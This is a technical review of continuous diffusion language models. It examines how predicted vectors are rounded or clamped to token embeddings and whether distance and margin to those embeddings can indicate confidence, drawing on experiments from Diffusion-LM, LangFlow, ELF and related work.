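# Rounding vectors to tokens in continuous diffusion language models, and what it reveals about confidence

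## Background: how a diffusion model writes text with vectors

A continuous diffusion language model is a neural network that writes text using vectors, which are lists of numbers. It starts with a random vector for each position in the passage and removes noise over many steps, until each vector is close to one that represents a word. A final step, called rounding, replaces each vector with a word. Most language models instead output a probability for every possible word before picking one. Some continuous diffusion models never output such probabilities, so almost the only evidence of how far to trust a word is how close its vector came to the nearest word's vector before rounding, and how much further away the next nearest was.

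### Tokens, embeddings and noise

These models handle tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually large. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 131,072 tokens. The vector that stands for a token is its embedding, and the embeddings in that paper are short, with 16 numbers each. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token it represents and 0 everywhere else. An embedding is static if a token has the same vector in every sentence, and contextual if the vector depends on the surrounding text.

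Diffusion needs a way to damage text a little at a time, and tokens do not offer one, since no vocabulary has an entry halfway between "dog" and "cat". Vectors do allow it. The usual method is to mix an embedding with Gaussian noise, that is, random numbers drawn from a bell curve:

noisy vector = α × embedding + σ × noise, with α² + σ² = 1

When α is 0.995 and σ is 0.1, the embedding is almost intact, and when the values are swapped, the vector is mostly noise. Some papers number the steps from noisy to clean and others from clean to noisy, so in this report "early" always means the noisy steps at the start of generation and "late" means the nearly clean steps at the end.

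The denoiser is the network that removes the noise. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train it. Researchers turn real text into embeddings, add noise at a randomly chosen level, and adjust the network to bring its output as close as possible to a target, such as the original embeddings. When the original embeddings are the target, the denoiser's output at each position is the predicted vector, its current estimate of the clean embedding.

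In the essay *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026), a researcher who built several early models of this kind, points out that most noise levels destroy either almost none or almost all of the information about which token was there. The network learns little from these levels, so designers try to concentrate training on the narrow range in between. Within that range, which tokens can still be told apart depends on how their embeddings are arranged. In Dieleman's example, a little noise might make "cat" indistinguishable from "dog" but still easy to tell from "umbrella".

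### One sentence from noise to text

Suppose a model is to write "the dog slept" and, for simplicity, each embedding has only two numbers, with "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0.8, 0.6). Generation begins with three random vectors. The denoiser receives all three at once and outputs three predicted vectors. At this early step, its input holds almost no information about the text, so the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is an average of all plausible embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. This average may not be near any token's embedding.

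The sampler, the procedure that runs the denoiser, moves toward that estimate gradually. At each step, it computes the next set of vectors with the mixing formula above, using the predicted vector in place of the embedding and slightly less noise than before. The noise may be a fresh random draw or the noise implied by the current state. The denoiser then runs again on the new vectors. Most models also give the denoiser its previous prediction as an extra input. This is called self-conditioning, and Dieleman credits it with a very large gain in quality.

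Partway through denoising, the third vector has moved towards verbs that suit an animal. This shifts the second vector too, because the denoiser processes the positions together. If the probabilities for the second position are now 60 percent for "dog" and 40 percent for "cat", the average is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.92, 0.24), which is 0.25 from "dog" and 0.38 from "cat". A few steps later, the probabilities might be 98 and 2 percent. The predicted vector is then about 0.01 from "dog", and rounding to the nearest embedding gives "dog".

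Rounding would also have given "dog" at 60 to 40. The finished sentence is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how close the alternative was. Some methods also round during generation and continue from the chosen token's embedding. This is called clamping, and it removes the in-between positions before the text is finished.

### Models that output probabilities and models that output vectors

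An autoregressive model, the dominant kind of language model, writes from left to right. It treats the probability of a passage as the product of the probability of each token given the ones before it. After "the", for example, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program chooses a token only after this step, so the chosen token and every alternative already have a probability.

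Discrete diffusion models also compute token probabilities. The most common type, masked diffusion, starts from a row of blanks, computes probabilities for each blank and fills in some of them at every step. A position is either blank or holds a definite token. *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a weakness, because tokens fixed early can clash with later ones and are hard to repair. A continuous model can keep a position between several tokens and settle on one only at the end. In the simplest designs, however, the state is a point in space with no probabilities attached.

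Whether a denoiser outputs token probabilities depends on how researchers train it. One family of methods uses regression. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, train the network to minimise the squared distance between its predicted vector and the true embedding. The network outputs only a vector the size of an embedding, without token probabilities, so a separate step must then match that vector to a token.

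The other family uses cross-entropy, the loss also used to train autoregressive models. At every step, the denoiser outputs a probability for every token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true token. The sampler still needs a vector, so it averages all the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Dieleman and colleagues introduced this method, which they called "score interpolation", in their model CDCD, and *LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains its model the same way.

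The probability-weighted average also minimises the squared error, as Dieleman and colleagues note, so perfect regression and cross-entropy denoisers would both produce (0.92, 0.24). The cross-entropy denoiser also gives the probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. One could work these out from the vector if there were only two candidate tokens, but not with 131,072 tokens and 16 dimensions, because many different sets of probabilities have the same average. In regression models, confidence therefore has to be inferred from the vector's geometry.

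The two families overlap. Yang and colleagues' denoiser outputs token probabilities, but about nine in ten of its training blocks use the squared error of the average embedding. The remaining tenth use cross-entropy, and only at the lowest noise level. Squared error constrains the average but not the individual probabilities behind it, so reading those probabilities as confidence at earlier steps calls for some caution. *Large Flow Language Models* (Chavan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies both losses throughout. In its tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), average accuracy on three benchmarks was 29.7 percent with squared error alone, 33.6 percent with cross-entropy alone, and 35.8 percent with both.

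Although cross-entropy does better than regression and also supplies probabilities, Dieleman gives a practical reason for still using regression. A network can assign a probability to each token when every token has one fixed vector, but contextual embeddings have no finite list of possible values. Models built on contextual embeddings, such as ELF, therefore predict vectors. Many of them add a decoder, a trained component that converts the final vectors into token scores, but the denoising still runs on vectors alone.

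The loss also affects the distances between embeddings, so a distance of 0.25 in one model is not comparable to the same distance in another. When researchers train the embeddings and denoiser together with squared error, the easiest way to reduce the error is to make all embeddings alike. Yang and colleagues saw this happen in part. More than 90 percent of the variation in their 16-dimensional embeddings fell into five dimensions until they added a penalty that spread the embeddings out. Cross-entropy instead pushes embeddings apart without limit, so Dieleman and colleagues fix every embedding's length at one.

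### What a confidence signal must do

A confidence signal is a number available during generation that should be higher where a token is more likely to be right. Closeness to the nearest embedding is one candidate. Such a number can pass or fail at least three separate tests.

One test of a confidence signal is whether it gives right tokens higher values than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right token has a higher value than a randomly picked wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because it does not require the signal to be a probability, so it also suits distances.

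Calibration also requires confidence to match how often tokens are right, so about 70 percent of all tokens given a confidence of 0.7 should be right. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighting each bin by its size. A raw distance is not on a scale from 0 to 1, so it must be converted to a confidence, using examples with known answers, before this error can be computed.

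A confidence signal can be well calibrated without ranking right tokens above wrong ones, and vice versa. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a degenerate case in which calibration error is zero while ranking is at chance. For example, a model could be right 70 percent of the time and assign 0.7 to every token. Conversely, a signal that gives 0.52 to every right token and 0.51 to every wrong one ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. Rescaling can improve calibration but not ranking, because a transformation that preserves the order of the values leaves AUROC unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains.

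A prediction is stable if the same token comes out after a slight shift in the predicted vector or the vectors around it. Stability is the property most directly tied to geometry, since a vector far from any boundary between tokens can move further before the nearest token changes. But a very stable prediction can still be wrong, as when the vector sits exactly on "cat" and the correct word is "dog".

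There is evidence of a similar gap in masked diffusion models. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) ran four of them 20 times on each question, for 32,000 runs in total. Features of a single run, including how early its output settled, predicted whether other runs would produce competing answers, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.753 for a prediction based only on the model and the benchmark. Yet the runs could agree unanimously on an incorrect answer. Agreement between repeated runs differs from resistance to a small shift in a vector, but an answer can be stable in either sense and still be wrong.

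All of this assumes that "right" has a meaning, which in free generation is not obvious. Researchers use three kinds of reference:

- **A known original token.** They add noise to real text and check whether the model recovers it. The answer is unambiguous, but the vectors come from damaged real text and may differ from those the model reaches when it starts from pure noise.
- **The model's own final choice.** This is available for any generated text. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, who compare simpler rounding methods with a model's full decoder, call the decoder's choices "fidelity targets, not semantic truth". A signal that predicts them well may be predicting the model's mistakes along with everything else.
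- **An outside judge.** This can be a benchmark with set answers, a human reader, or a second language model that scores how predictable the text is. Dieleman warns that the last option favours whatever the second model happens to handle well.

A result obtained with one reference may not hold with another. In open-ended writing, several tokens could be equally acceptable, so a token that differs from the original is not necessarily an error.

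### The field in late 2026

Dieleman, writing in August 2026, recounts a burst of work on continuous diffusion language models in 2022, followed by a near-total shift to discrete diffusion after 2023. One possible cause was a 2023 estimate that a leading continuous model needed 64 times as much training computation as an autoregressive one. Dieleman attributes the 2026 revival of continuous models mainly to speed. A discrete model that fills in many tokens at once treats them as independent of one another, whereas researchers can in principle compress a continuous model's many steps into a few without that limitation. The new continuous models rival discrete ones in performance. Yang and colleagues report an average of 71.2 percent on six mathematics and coding benchmarks for their model with 8 billion parameters, against 70.2 percent for a masked diffusion model of the same size and design.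 After further training on instructions, their model scored slightly lower than the masked one, at 59.1 against 59.9 percent on ten benchmarks. Chavan and colleagues, with 7 billion parameters and enough denoising steps, exceeded the accuracy of an autoregressive model fine-tuned on the same data. *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Davis, Roos and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hybrid, which also reveals some tokens outright during training, beat discrete diffusion on four of six tests at 1.7 billion parameters. As late as June, *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) had suggested that continuous diffusion may be a poor match for language, partly because turning vectors back into tokens introduces errors. That paper tested only discrete models, and the autumn results count against its broader suggestion, but not against its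 point about rounding.

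## Rounding and clamping in Diffusion-LM, and experiments that vary them

The rounding step and the clamping trick both come from Diffusion-LM, a regression model that Li and colleagues published in 2022. It is small by today's standards, with 80 million parameters and passages of 64 tokens. Li and colleagues trained one version on 50,000 restaurant reviews and another on 98,000 five-sentence stories with a vocabulary of 11,000 words. Later models have kept, loosened or dropped its method of converting vectors back to words. Few of the experiments with these methods were designed to study confidence, but some are relevant to what a vector's distance to an embedding means.

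### Learning the embeddings and the rounding step together

Diffusion-LM's embeddings have 16 dimensions for the reviews and 128 for the stories. Li and colleagues train them together with the denoiser because fixed embeddings, whether random or taken from another model, gave worse results in early trials. In the trained model, words with the same part of speech tend to cluster. When a predicted vector lands near the wrong word, that word will therefore often still fit the grammar, which makes the error hard to spot in the finished text.

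Ordinary diffusion starts from continuous data such as pixels, so Diffusion-LM adds a step that turns each word into a continuous vector, x₀, by adding a little Gaussian noise to the word's embedding. The model treats x₀ as clean data. The noise schedule starts at a standard deviation of 0.1. If the added step uses noise of that size, x₀ typically lies about 0.1 × √16 = 0.4 from its embedding in 16 dimensions, and about 1.1 from it in 128. Even clean vectors are then slightly off their embeddings, so a nonzero distance to the nearest embedding doesn't by itself indicate doubt. The schedule starts this high because less noise would rarely change which embedding is nearest, so the network would learn little from removing it.

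The rounding step turns each vector back into a word. It gives every word in the vocabulary a score based on the vector, converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and picks the most probable word. It handles each position separately, so the vectors must represent words that fit together before rounding begins.

The training loss is a sum of three parts:

- the squared distance between the denoiser's output and its target, at every step except the last
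- the squared distance between the word's exact embedding and the denoiser's output at the last step
- the negative logarithm of the probability that the rounding step gives the true word.

Another small penalty stops the embeddings from growing so long that noise no longer obscures them. The rounding term also discourages the embeddings from converging, because rounding could not recover the right token if embeddings were identical.

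The rounding term uses x₀, the true embedding plus slight noise, rather than the denoiser's prediction. The rounding step is therefore trained on vectors close to the right embedding and hardly ever on vectors between two words' embeddings. Its probabilities for those in-between vectors are extrapolations, which is one reason not to read them as the denoiser's own confidence.

There is also an ambiguity about the scores. The paper calls the rounding step a softmax without specifying what goes into it, whereas it defines clamping by the nearest embedding. A common way to score a word is the dot product of the predicted vector x and the word's embedding e, and this can give a different answer from distance. Expanding the squared distance shows why:

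‖x − e‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x·e + ‖e‖²

The first term is the same for every word, so the nearest embedding is the one with the largest x·e − ½‖e‖². Ranking words by the dot product alone omits ½‖e‖² and so favours long embeddings. Suppose "dog" is at (1, 0), another word is at (2, 1), and the predicted vector is exactly (1, 0). The nearest word is "dog", at distance zero, but the other word has the larger dot product, 2 compared with 1.

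The two rules always agree only if all embeddings have the same length, which is not a safe assumption. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) cites earlier work in which rarer words had longer embeddings, and rescales every embedding after each training update to remove the difference. Without such rescaling, a margin between dot-product logits and a margin between distances can favor different words.

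### Why the predicted vectors did not settle on a word

If denoising worked perfectly, the last predicted vector at each position would lie on a word's embedding, and rounding would be trivial. Li and colleagues found that the vector often did not match any single word. They give no figures for how often this happened or how far off the vectors were.

Their explanation is that the standard loss trains the denoiser to predict the average of the next, slightly less noisy state. With thousands of steps, that state is almost the same as the current one, so the denoiser can predict it well without identifying the final word. The need to end on an embedding affects the loss only in the last few steps.

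A formula in the paper's appendix quantifies this. The error in the predicted state equals the error in the implied clean vector multiplied by a weight that depends on the step. With the paper's noise schedule and 2,000 steps, the weight is about 0.05 ten steps before the end and about 0.0009 halfway through. Because the loss squares the error, the same error in the implied clean vector counts roughly 3,000 times as much ten steps before the end as it does halfway through.

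To fix this, Diffusion-LM trains the network to predict x₀ directly at every step, weighting all steps equally. The paper reports that models trained this way quickly learn to centre their predictions on word embeddings, but this can only be true once the noise is low enough to reveal the word. Early predictions are still averages of the plausible embeddings, so the new target does not remove the in-between vectors early in generation.

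The paper tests the design by generating 500 samples per model and measuring their perplexity with a fine-tuned GPT-2. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and lower is better. Models that predict x₀ did well at every embedding size, while models that predict the added noise, the usual choice for images, worked with short embeddings but failed with longer ones. Learned embeddings beat random ones on both datasets, by a wider margin on the stories. The paper shows these results only as plots, and the appendix still has the placeholder "xx percent" where the two margins between learned and random embeddings should be.

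The comparison is good evidence that predicting x₀ gives more fluent text, but weaker evidence for the paper's explanation of why. The explanation blames predicting the next state, whereas the rival model predicts noise. Perplexity also doesn't measure how close the vectors came to an embedding. A model could produce fluent text from vectors that are far from any word's embedding, because rounding turns each vector into a word regardless of the distance.

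### One clamped step in numbers

Clamping applies the same idea during generation. The ordinary update puts the predicted vector into the mixing formula given earlier and adds fresh noise. With clamping, the sampler first replaces the predicted vector with the nearest word embedding:

next vector = √ᾱ × nearest embedding + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

Here ᾱ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises towards 1 as generation proceeds.

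In the earlier example, "dog" is at (1, 0) and "cat" is at (0.8, 0.6). Suppose √ᾱ is 0.8, √(1 − ᾱ) is 0.6, and the random draw is (0.5, −0.3), so the noise adds (0.3, −0.18). The table compares a prediction that reflects odds of 60 to 40 for "dog" with one that reflects odds of 98 to 2.

| Odds of "dog" to "cat" | Predicted vector | Distance to "dog" | Next vector, no clamping | Next vector, clamping |
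|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | (0.92, 0.24) | 0.25 | (1.04, 0.01) | (1.10, −0.18) |
| 98 to 2 | (0.996, 0.012) | 0.01 | (1.10, −0.17) | (1.10, −0.18) |

Clamping replaces the vector with the chosen embedding in both cases, so the distance to that embedding becomes zero. Without clamping, the two vectors would still differ, and the denoiser could respond to that difference at the next step.

Clamping also stops the distance margin from indicating confidence. Before clamping, the margin is 0.08 in the doubtful case and 0.38 in the confident one. Afterwards it is 0.40 in both, which is the squared distance between "dog" and "cat". The margin of a clamped vector depends on how close the chosen word is to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, so it would be the same in any sentence.

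The paper's appendix describes a slightly different sampler, in which the next vector also contains a share of the current noisy vector. Halfway through a 2,000-step generation, the formula gives the current vector a weight of about 0.999 and the prediction about 0.001. Each step still discards the distance to the nearest word, but the state blends many past choices, whereas the update in the main text keeps only the latest one. If the nearest word switched back and forth between "dog" and "cat", the state would lie between them and could retain some trace of the switching.

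Li and colleagues say that clamping too early is risky because the model has not yet determined which words to use. They suggest tuning the step at which clamping starts, but add that clamping at every step does little harm. In that case, anyone using nearest distance as a confidence signal has to record it before each clamp.

*Quantized Embedding Vectors for Controllable Diffusion Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) modifies Diffusion-LM by restricting each number in an embedding to a few values, for example −1, 0 and 1, and reports lower perplexity. This would also make margins harder to interpret. With those values, the squared distance between two embeddings is always a whole number, so many words can tie as the closest neighbour.

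### Clamping improves scores and reduces variety

Buzzard compares generation with and without clamping, which Diffusion-LM's ablations do not. The comparison uses a model that paraphrases questions from Quora. The model has embeddings of 128 numbers and takes three hours to train on one graphics processor. The next table gives the results at 5 and 20 denoising steps. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure word overlap with a reference paraphrase, and BERTScore measures similarity of meaning. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between five outputs for the same question, so a higher value means less variety.

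| Setting | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, no clamping | 30.75 | 54.86 | 76.31 | 59.54 |
| 5 steps, clamping | 34.24 | 57.97 | 77.52 | 81.76 |
| 20 steps, no clamping | 28.86 | 53.53 | 75.50 | 55.42 |
| 20 steps, clamping | 34.17 | 57.82 | 77.68 | 78.39 |

Clamping raises every quality score at both settings but greatly reduces variety. Buzzard attributes the better scores to clamping bringing back vectors that can otherwise drift away from the region around real embeddings, where the denoiser was trained. Variety falls because clamping commits the model to one sequence of words earlier.

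These two effects are hard to separate in the table, because overlap with a single reference rewards the most typical wording, and any method that reduces variety may gain points without making better choices. Stochastic clamping helps to separate them. The sampler draws a token at random, with closer tokens more likely. At temperature zero it always takes the nearest token, and higher temperatures give distant tokens a better chance. (The paper's formulas omit the minus sign that would make closer tokens score higher, but the text makes the intention clear.) Buzzard applies this at every step and compares it with a model that makes the random choice only at the end. At equal variety, the model that clamps at every step scores better, so its advantage does not come only from reduced variety.

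Quality falls as the temperature rises, and falls quickly above a temperature of 1. Within one position, then, closer tokens are better choices on average than more distant ones, which is the closest these experiments come to evidence that distance carries information about correctness. This result does not show that the resulting probabilities are calibrated, and it does not compare different positions, as a confidence signal must. For example, a reader who knows that "dog" is a better choice than "cat" at one position still doesn't know whether "dog" is more trustworthy than the verb after it.

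The evaluation has other limits, which the author acknowledges. It covers one dataset, and the model receives the length of the correct answer in advance, which inflates its scores compared with other systems. The comparison between clamped and unclamped versions is fairer, since both receive the length.

Later work found no such advantage for the top-ranked word. *GRAFT* (2026) reports tests of a stricter form of clamping, which writes a decoded word into the running state partway through generation and holds it there. Words drawn at random from the model's probabilities performed about as well as the most probable words. A check with 400,000 draws found the correct share of unlikely words, which suggests that the result was not caused by low-precision random numbers making the sampler favour likely ones. In the part of generation where *GRAFT* reads words from the model, the top word has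 a probability of only about 0.38, so several candidates may have been equally suitable, but a higher probability was still not much of a guide to which word would suit the passage best.

### Nearest distance also depends on the sampler's settings

Buzzard tracks the average distance from the predicted vector to the nearest token embedding over 20 steps of generation. The distance shrinks as the noise decreases. At the noisiest step, even with clamping on, the distance before the clamp is above 5. Embeddings in this model have a length of about 11.3, so the predicted vector starts nearly half an embedding's length from the closest token, and clamping it at that point moves it a long way on little evidence.

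The same plot contains a warning for anyone who wants to use distance as confidence. It includes runs with classifier-free guidance, a method that computes the prediction once with the input question and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without input + s × (prediction with input − prediction without input)

Setting s to 1 gives the ordinary prediction. When the guidance strength was constant, BLEU was highest at s = 2.5, but in those runs the distance to the nearest embedding at the end of generation was well above that of the unguided model. When guidance weakened over time, the final distance fell back to the unguided level. A larger final distance therefore accompanied better text on average, because guidance itself pushes vectors past the embeddings. A distance threshold set on unguided output would flag many tokens in guided output for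 no good reason.

The order of guidance and clamping matters for the same reason. If the sampler applies guidance first, the vector may be so far from any embedding that the nearest one is almost arbitrary. Clamping both predictions before combining them gave a better balance of quality and variety in every comparison. It also limits guidance to positions where the input changes the chosen token, because the difference between the predictions is zero wherever both round to the same token.

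### The gap between training and generation

A more general cause of drift is that the model trains on noisy embeddings of real words but generates from its own previous predictions, so an early mistake affects every later step. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Diffusion Model Achieve Better Performance in Text Generation?*, measured the distance between the states that a model produces and those it would see in training, and found that it was larger at noisier steps. Training partly on the model's own output improved the stories it wrote.

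They then gave finished models some extra training with what they call a distance penalty. This penalty is the squared difference between the network's predictions at neighbouring steps, so it encourages predictions to stay the same as noise decreases. Despite its name, it does not measure distance to an embedding. On the story dataset, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 4 increased BLEU-2, a measure of overlap in short word sequences, from 8.23 to 8.81 and reduced perplexity from 99.3 to 81.1. A measure of variety, based on the share of distinct word pairs, fell from 25.5 to 17.3. The model with a weight of 0 also received the extra training, so the penalty accounts for the changes.

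Tang and colleagues describe clamping at every step as part of the sampling method, and attribute the low variety of their samples to it. They do not test this by turning clamping off. Buzzard's figures suggest they are at least partly right. But variety also fell as the penalty grew, when only the training had changed, so clamping cannot be the whole explanation.

The mismatch is one reason distances measured on damaged real text may not carry over to generated text. The penalty also trains the model to repeat its previous prediction, whether or not that prediction is right, so a token that stops changing early is weaker evidence of a correct choice than it would be without the penalty.

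The paper also varies how 20 steps are divided across generation. Using 12 of them in the first, noisiest third produced better stories than dividing the 20 evenly or running the full 2,000 steps. The early part of generation, when vectors are far from every embedding, appears to have a large influence on the final text, and a distance recorded only at the last step does not reflect this stage.

### Feeding back an average embedding: LangFlow

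LangFlow, the cross-entropy model of Chen and colleagues, ties each step to the vocabulary less strictly than clamping does. At every step, the sampler moves the noisy vector towards the probability-weighted average of the embeddings. At odds of 60 to 40, it keeps the point between the two embeddings, which clamping would replace with "dog". The average always lies within the region that the embeddings span, which limits one kind of drift.

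The program adds no new noise during sampling, so the starting noise determines the entire path. At the end, it runs the denoiser once more and takes the most probable token at each position, never looking for a nearest embedding.

Chen and colleagues also use the final probabilities to estimate how likely the model is to produce a given text. To do this, they draw the last token at random from the probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. These probabilities describe only which token produced the last vector, when almost no noise is left. That vector can identify "dog" almost perfectly even if "dog" and "cat" were nearly equally likely a few steps earlier.

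The model reached a perplexity of 36.5 on text in the style of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, which made it competitive with the best discrete diffusion models. This shows that a continuous model can generate good text without committing to tokens at intermediate steps, but not that averaging is better than clamping. The paper credits the improvement to the noise schedule and self-conditioning, both of which keep the averaging.

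### Rounding only once: ELF

*ELF* (Embedded Language Flows; Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in keeping tokens out of the process. It uses contextual embeddings from the encoder of T5, a pretrained language model, and keeps the encoder's parameters fixed during training. The encoder converts each sentence into vectors of 512 numbers. Only training requires the encoder, because generation starts from noise.

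A single network both denoises and decodes, and an extra input selects the mode. In denoising mode, which accounts for 80 percent of training, it receives noisy vectors and predicts the clean ones, with a squared-error loss. In decoding mode, the other 20 percent, it receives deliberately corrupted embeddings, since recovering tokens from perfect ones would be too easy. It cleans them up, and a matrix then turns each vector into a score for every token, with a cross-entropy loss. To generate text, the sampler runs the network in denoising mode for all steps, then once in decoding mode, and picks the highest-scoring token at each position.

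ELF's training partly supports Diffusion-LM's reasoning. The network predicts the clean vector at every step, as in Diffusion-LM's remedy. When Hu and colleagues had it predict the direction of movement instead, it performed poorly in combination with the shared decoding mode. But ELF's loss weights the steps unequally, counting an error in the clean vector 25 times as much when the mixture is 90 percent clean as when it is half noise. Heavy emphasis on late steps therefore does not by itself make training fail, and what the network has to predict seems to matter at least as much.

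Two of the ablations vary how the model converts between tokens and vectors. Both evaluate the generated text by its perplexity under GPT-2 Large and by its entropy, which measures how varied the words are. In the first, contextual embeddings beat static ones. The pretrained encoder did best, slightly ahead of one trained from scratch. Among static embeddings, those taken from T5 came first and random ones second. Embeddings learned together with the denoiser came last, whereas in Diffusion-LM learned embeddings had beaten random ones. Hu and colleagues suspect that learning both at once is difficult. The two models also differ in their losses, embedding sizes and data, any of which could have contributed to the reversal.

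The second ablation replaces the shared network with a separate decoder, trained beforehand to recover tokens from masked and noisy embeddings. The separate decoder gave a similar balance of perplexity and variety, although the shared network could reach lower perplexity. Good final decoding does not seem to require the decoder and denoiser to share parameters.

ELF also deals with accumulated error without clamping. One of its samplers adds a little noise at each step and raises the noise level given to the network to match. With few steps, this sampler gave much lower perplexity than the version without added noise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the noise reduces the build-up of errors. Unlike clamping, adding noise lets a vector stay between several possible words.

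A single rounding step at the end is enough for strong results. With 105 million parameters, ELF scored 26.4 BLEU on German-to-English translation. CDCD, which returns to an average of token embeddings at every step, scored 24.9, and an autoregressive model of similar size scored 25.2. On web text, ELF reached a perplexity of 24 in 32 steps. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of rounding once, because ELF also differs in its embeddings and its use of guidance. None of the ablations described here adds intermediate rounding to the same model. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure, because it can fall when a model avoids rare words.

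ELF's contextual embeddings make confidence harder to measure because they provide no fixed set of points from which to compute a nearest distance. ELF does produce a logit margin, but only once, after a decoding pass trained to recover the right token from a corrupted vector with help from the surrounding vectors. A wide margin can therefore mean either that the denoiser produced a vector that clearly identified one token, or that the vector was ambiguous and the decoder inferred the token from context.

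## Theory: what distance and margin can say about confidence

A vector can lie away from its token's embedding because noise moved it, or because the denoiser spread probability over several tokens and output an average of their embeddings. If noise moved it, the margin, meaning how much closer the vector is to the nearest token than to the second-closest, converts exactly into a probability. This conversion usually fails for an average, which can even land on the embedding of a token to which the denoiser gave no probability. Steps below that don't name a paper are short calculations, not published results.

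### A token's embedding plus noise

Suppose a vector x is a token's embedding plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every direction. Dividing the earlier mixing formula by α puts the denoiser's training inputs in this form, with s = σ/α. When α is 0.995 and σ is 0.1, s is about 0.1.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each token v. It multiplies the token's prior probability, p(v), by the likelihood of the noise that would carry its embedding to x. Gaussian noise becomes less likely as the squared distance grows:

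P(v given x) ∝ p(v) × exp(−d² / 2s²)

Here d is the distance from x to the embedding of v. Davis and colleagues publish an equivalent formula. Dividing the nearest token's probability by the runner-up's and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

log-odds = (d₂² − d₁²) / 2s² + log(p₁ / p₂)

The first numerator is the distance margin, which determines the confidence only together with the noise level and the priors. The nearest distance, d₁, is not enough, as the table shows for two tokens with equal priors.

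| Nearest distance | Runner-up's distance | Margin | Noise level s | Probability of nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 78% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | almost 100% |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 58% |

In the second row, the nearest token is more than twice as far away as in the first, yet the choice is almost certain. The last two rows have the same geometry as the first, so their confidence differs only because of the noise level.

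As in the earlier figures for Diffusion-LM, nearest distance mostly reflects the noise level and the number of dimensions. At s = 0.2, a distance of 1 is normal in 25 dimensions, but in two dimensions noise is at least that long only about four times in a million. The formula would still make the nearer token far more probable, because it is based on the assumption that one of the two is the source. An unusually large distance is a reason to doubt that assumption, so nearest distance is more useful for spotting stray vectors than for choosing between tokens.

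Some evidence links bad text to denoised vectors that lie far from the embeddings of the words they decode to. *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility* (2026) trains ELF on two sets of embeddings and measures this distance for each vector. The set that produced more invalid and uncertain vectors also produced more grammatical mistakes. The comparison relies on inspecting samples from two different embedding spaces, so it doesn't establish that those vectors decoded to the wrong words.

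### Context and the rest of the vocabulary

Because the noise at each position is independent, the prior p(v) in the formula can be the token's probability given all the other noisy vectors in the passage, rather than just its overall frequency. The margin at one position then measures only the evidence from that position's vector, and the evidence from context enters through the prior.

In the first row of the table, the margin contributes 1.25 to the log-odds, which gives the nearest token a probability of 78 percent when the context favours neither token. If the context favours the nearest token by 20 to 1, its probability rises to 99 percent. If the context favours the runner-up by 10 to 1, it falls to 26 percent, and the nearest token is no longer the best choice. A signal based on the margin alone would be the same in all three cases.

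Odds against the runner-up also ignore the other tokens. Suppose ten rivals, rather than one, lie at a distance of 0.55. The nearest token is still about 3.5 times as likely as each of them, but its probability is only 26 percent. This matters more as the vocabulary grows. *CANDI* (2025) added noise to GPT-2's embeddings and checked whether a wrong token had become the closest, running 1,000 simulations for each vocabulary size and noise level. With larger vocabularies, even small amounts of noise were more likely to make a wrong token the closest, while a continuous measure of the damage stayed roughly the same.

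Summing over the whole vocabulary solves this problem, and the resulting probabilities are calibrated as long as the assumptions hold. Davis and colleagues prove that, for one-hot vectors with equal priors, the average top probability equals the share of vectors that round to the right token. More generally, Bayes' rule guarantees that tokens with a probability of 0.78 are right 78 percent of the time. This guarantee covers real embeddings with added noise, but not the vectors a model produces on its own.

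The formula is still useful in practice. Davis and colleagues used it, with equal priors, to compute an average embedding from each noisy vector, and gave that average to a 16-dimensional model as an extra input. The model's best accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 12.0 to 18.4 percent. The average adds no information to the noisy vector, so they attribute the gain to a better representation of the same evidence.

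### How far the vector is from a different answer

Stability depends on a different quantity. The boundary between two tokens is the set of points equally far from both embeddings. If D is the distance between those embeddings, moving the vector one unit directly from the nearest towards the runner-up reduces the margin by 2D. The distance to the boundary is therefore

distance to boundary = (d₂² − d₁²) / 2D

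In the earlier example, where the odds between "dog" and "cat" are 60 to 40, the margin is 0.08 and D is 0.63, so the vector is 0.06 from the boundary. If the embeddings were 2 apart, a vector with the same margin would be only 0.02 from the boundary. With the same noise level and equal priors, the odds would be the same in both cases, but a smaller shift would change the answer in the second.

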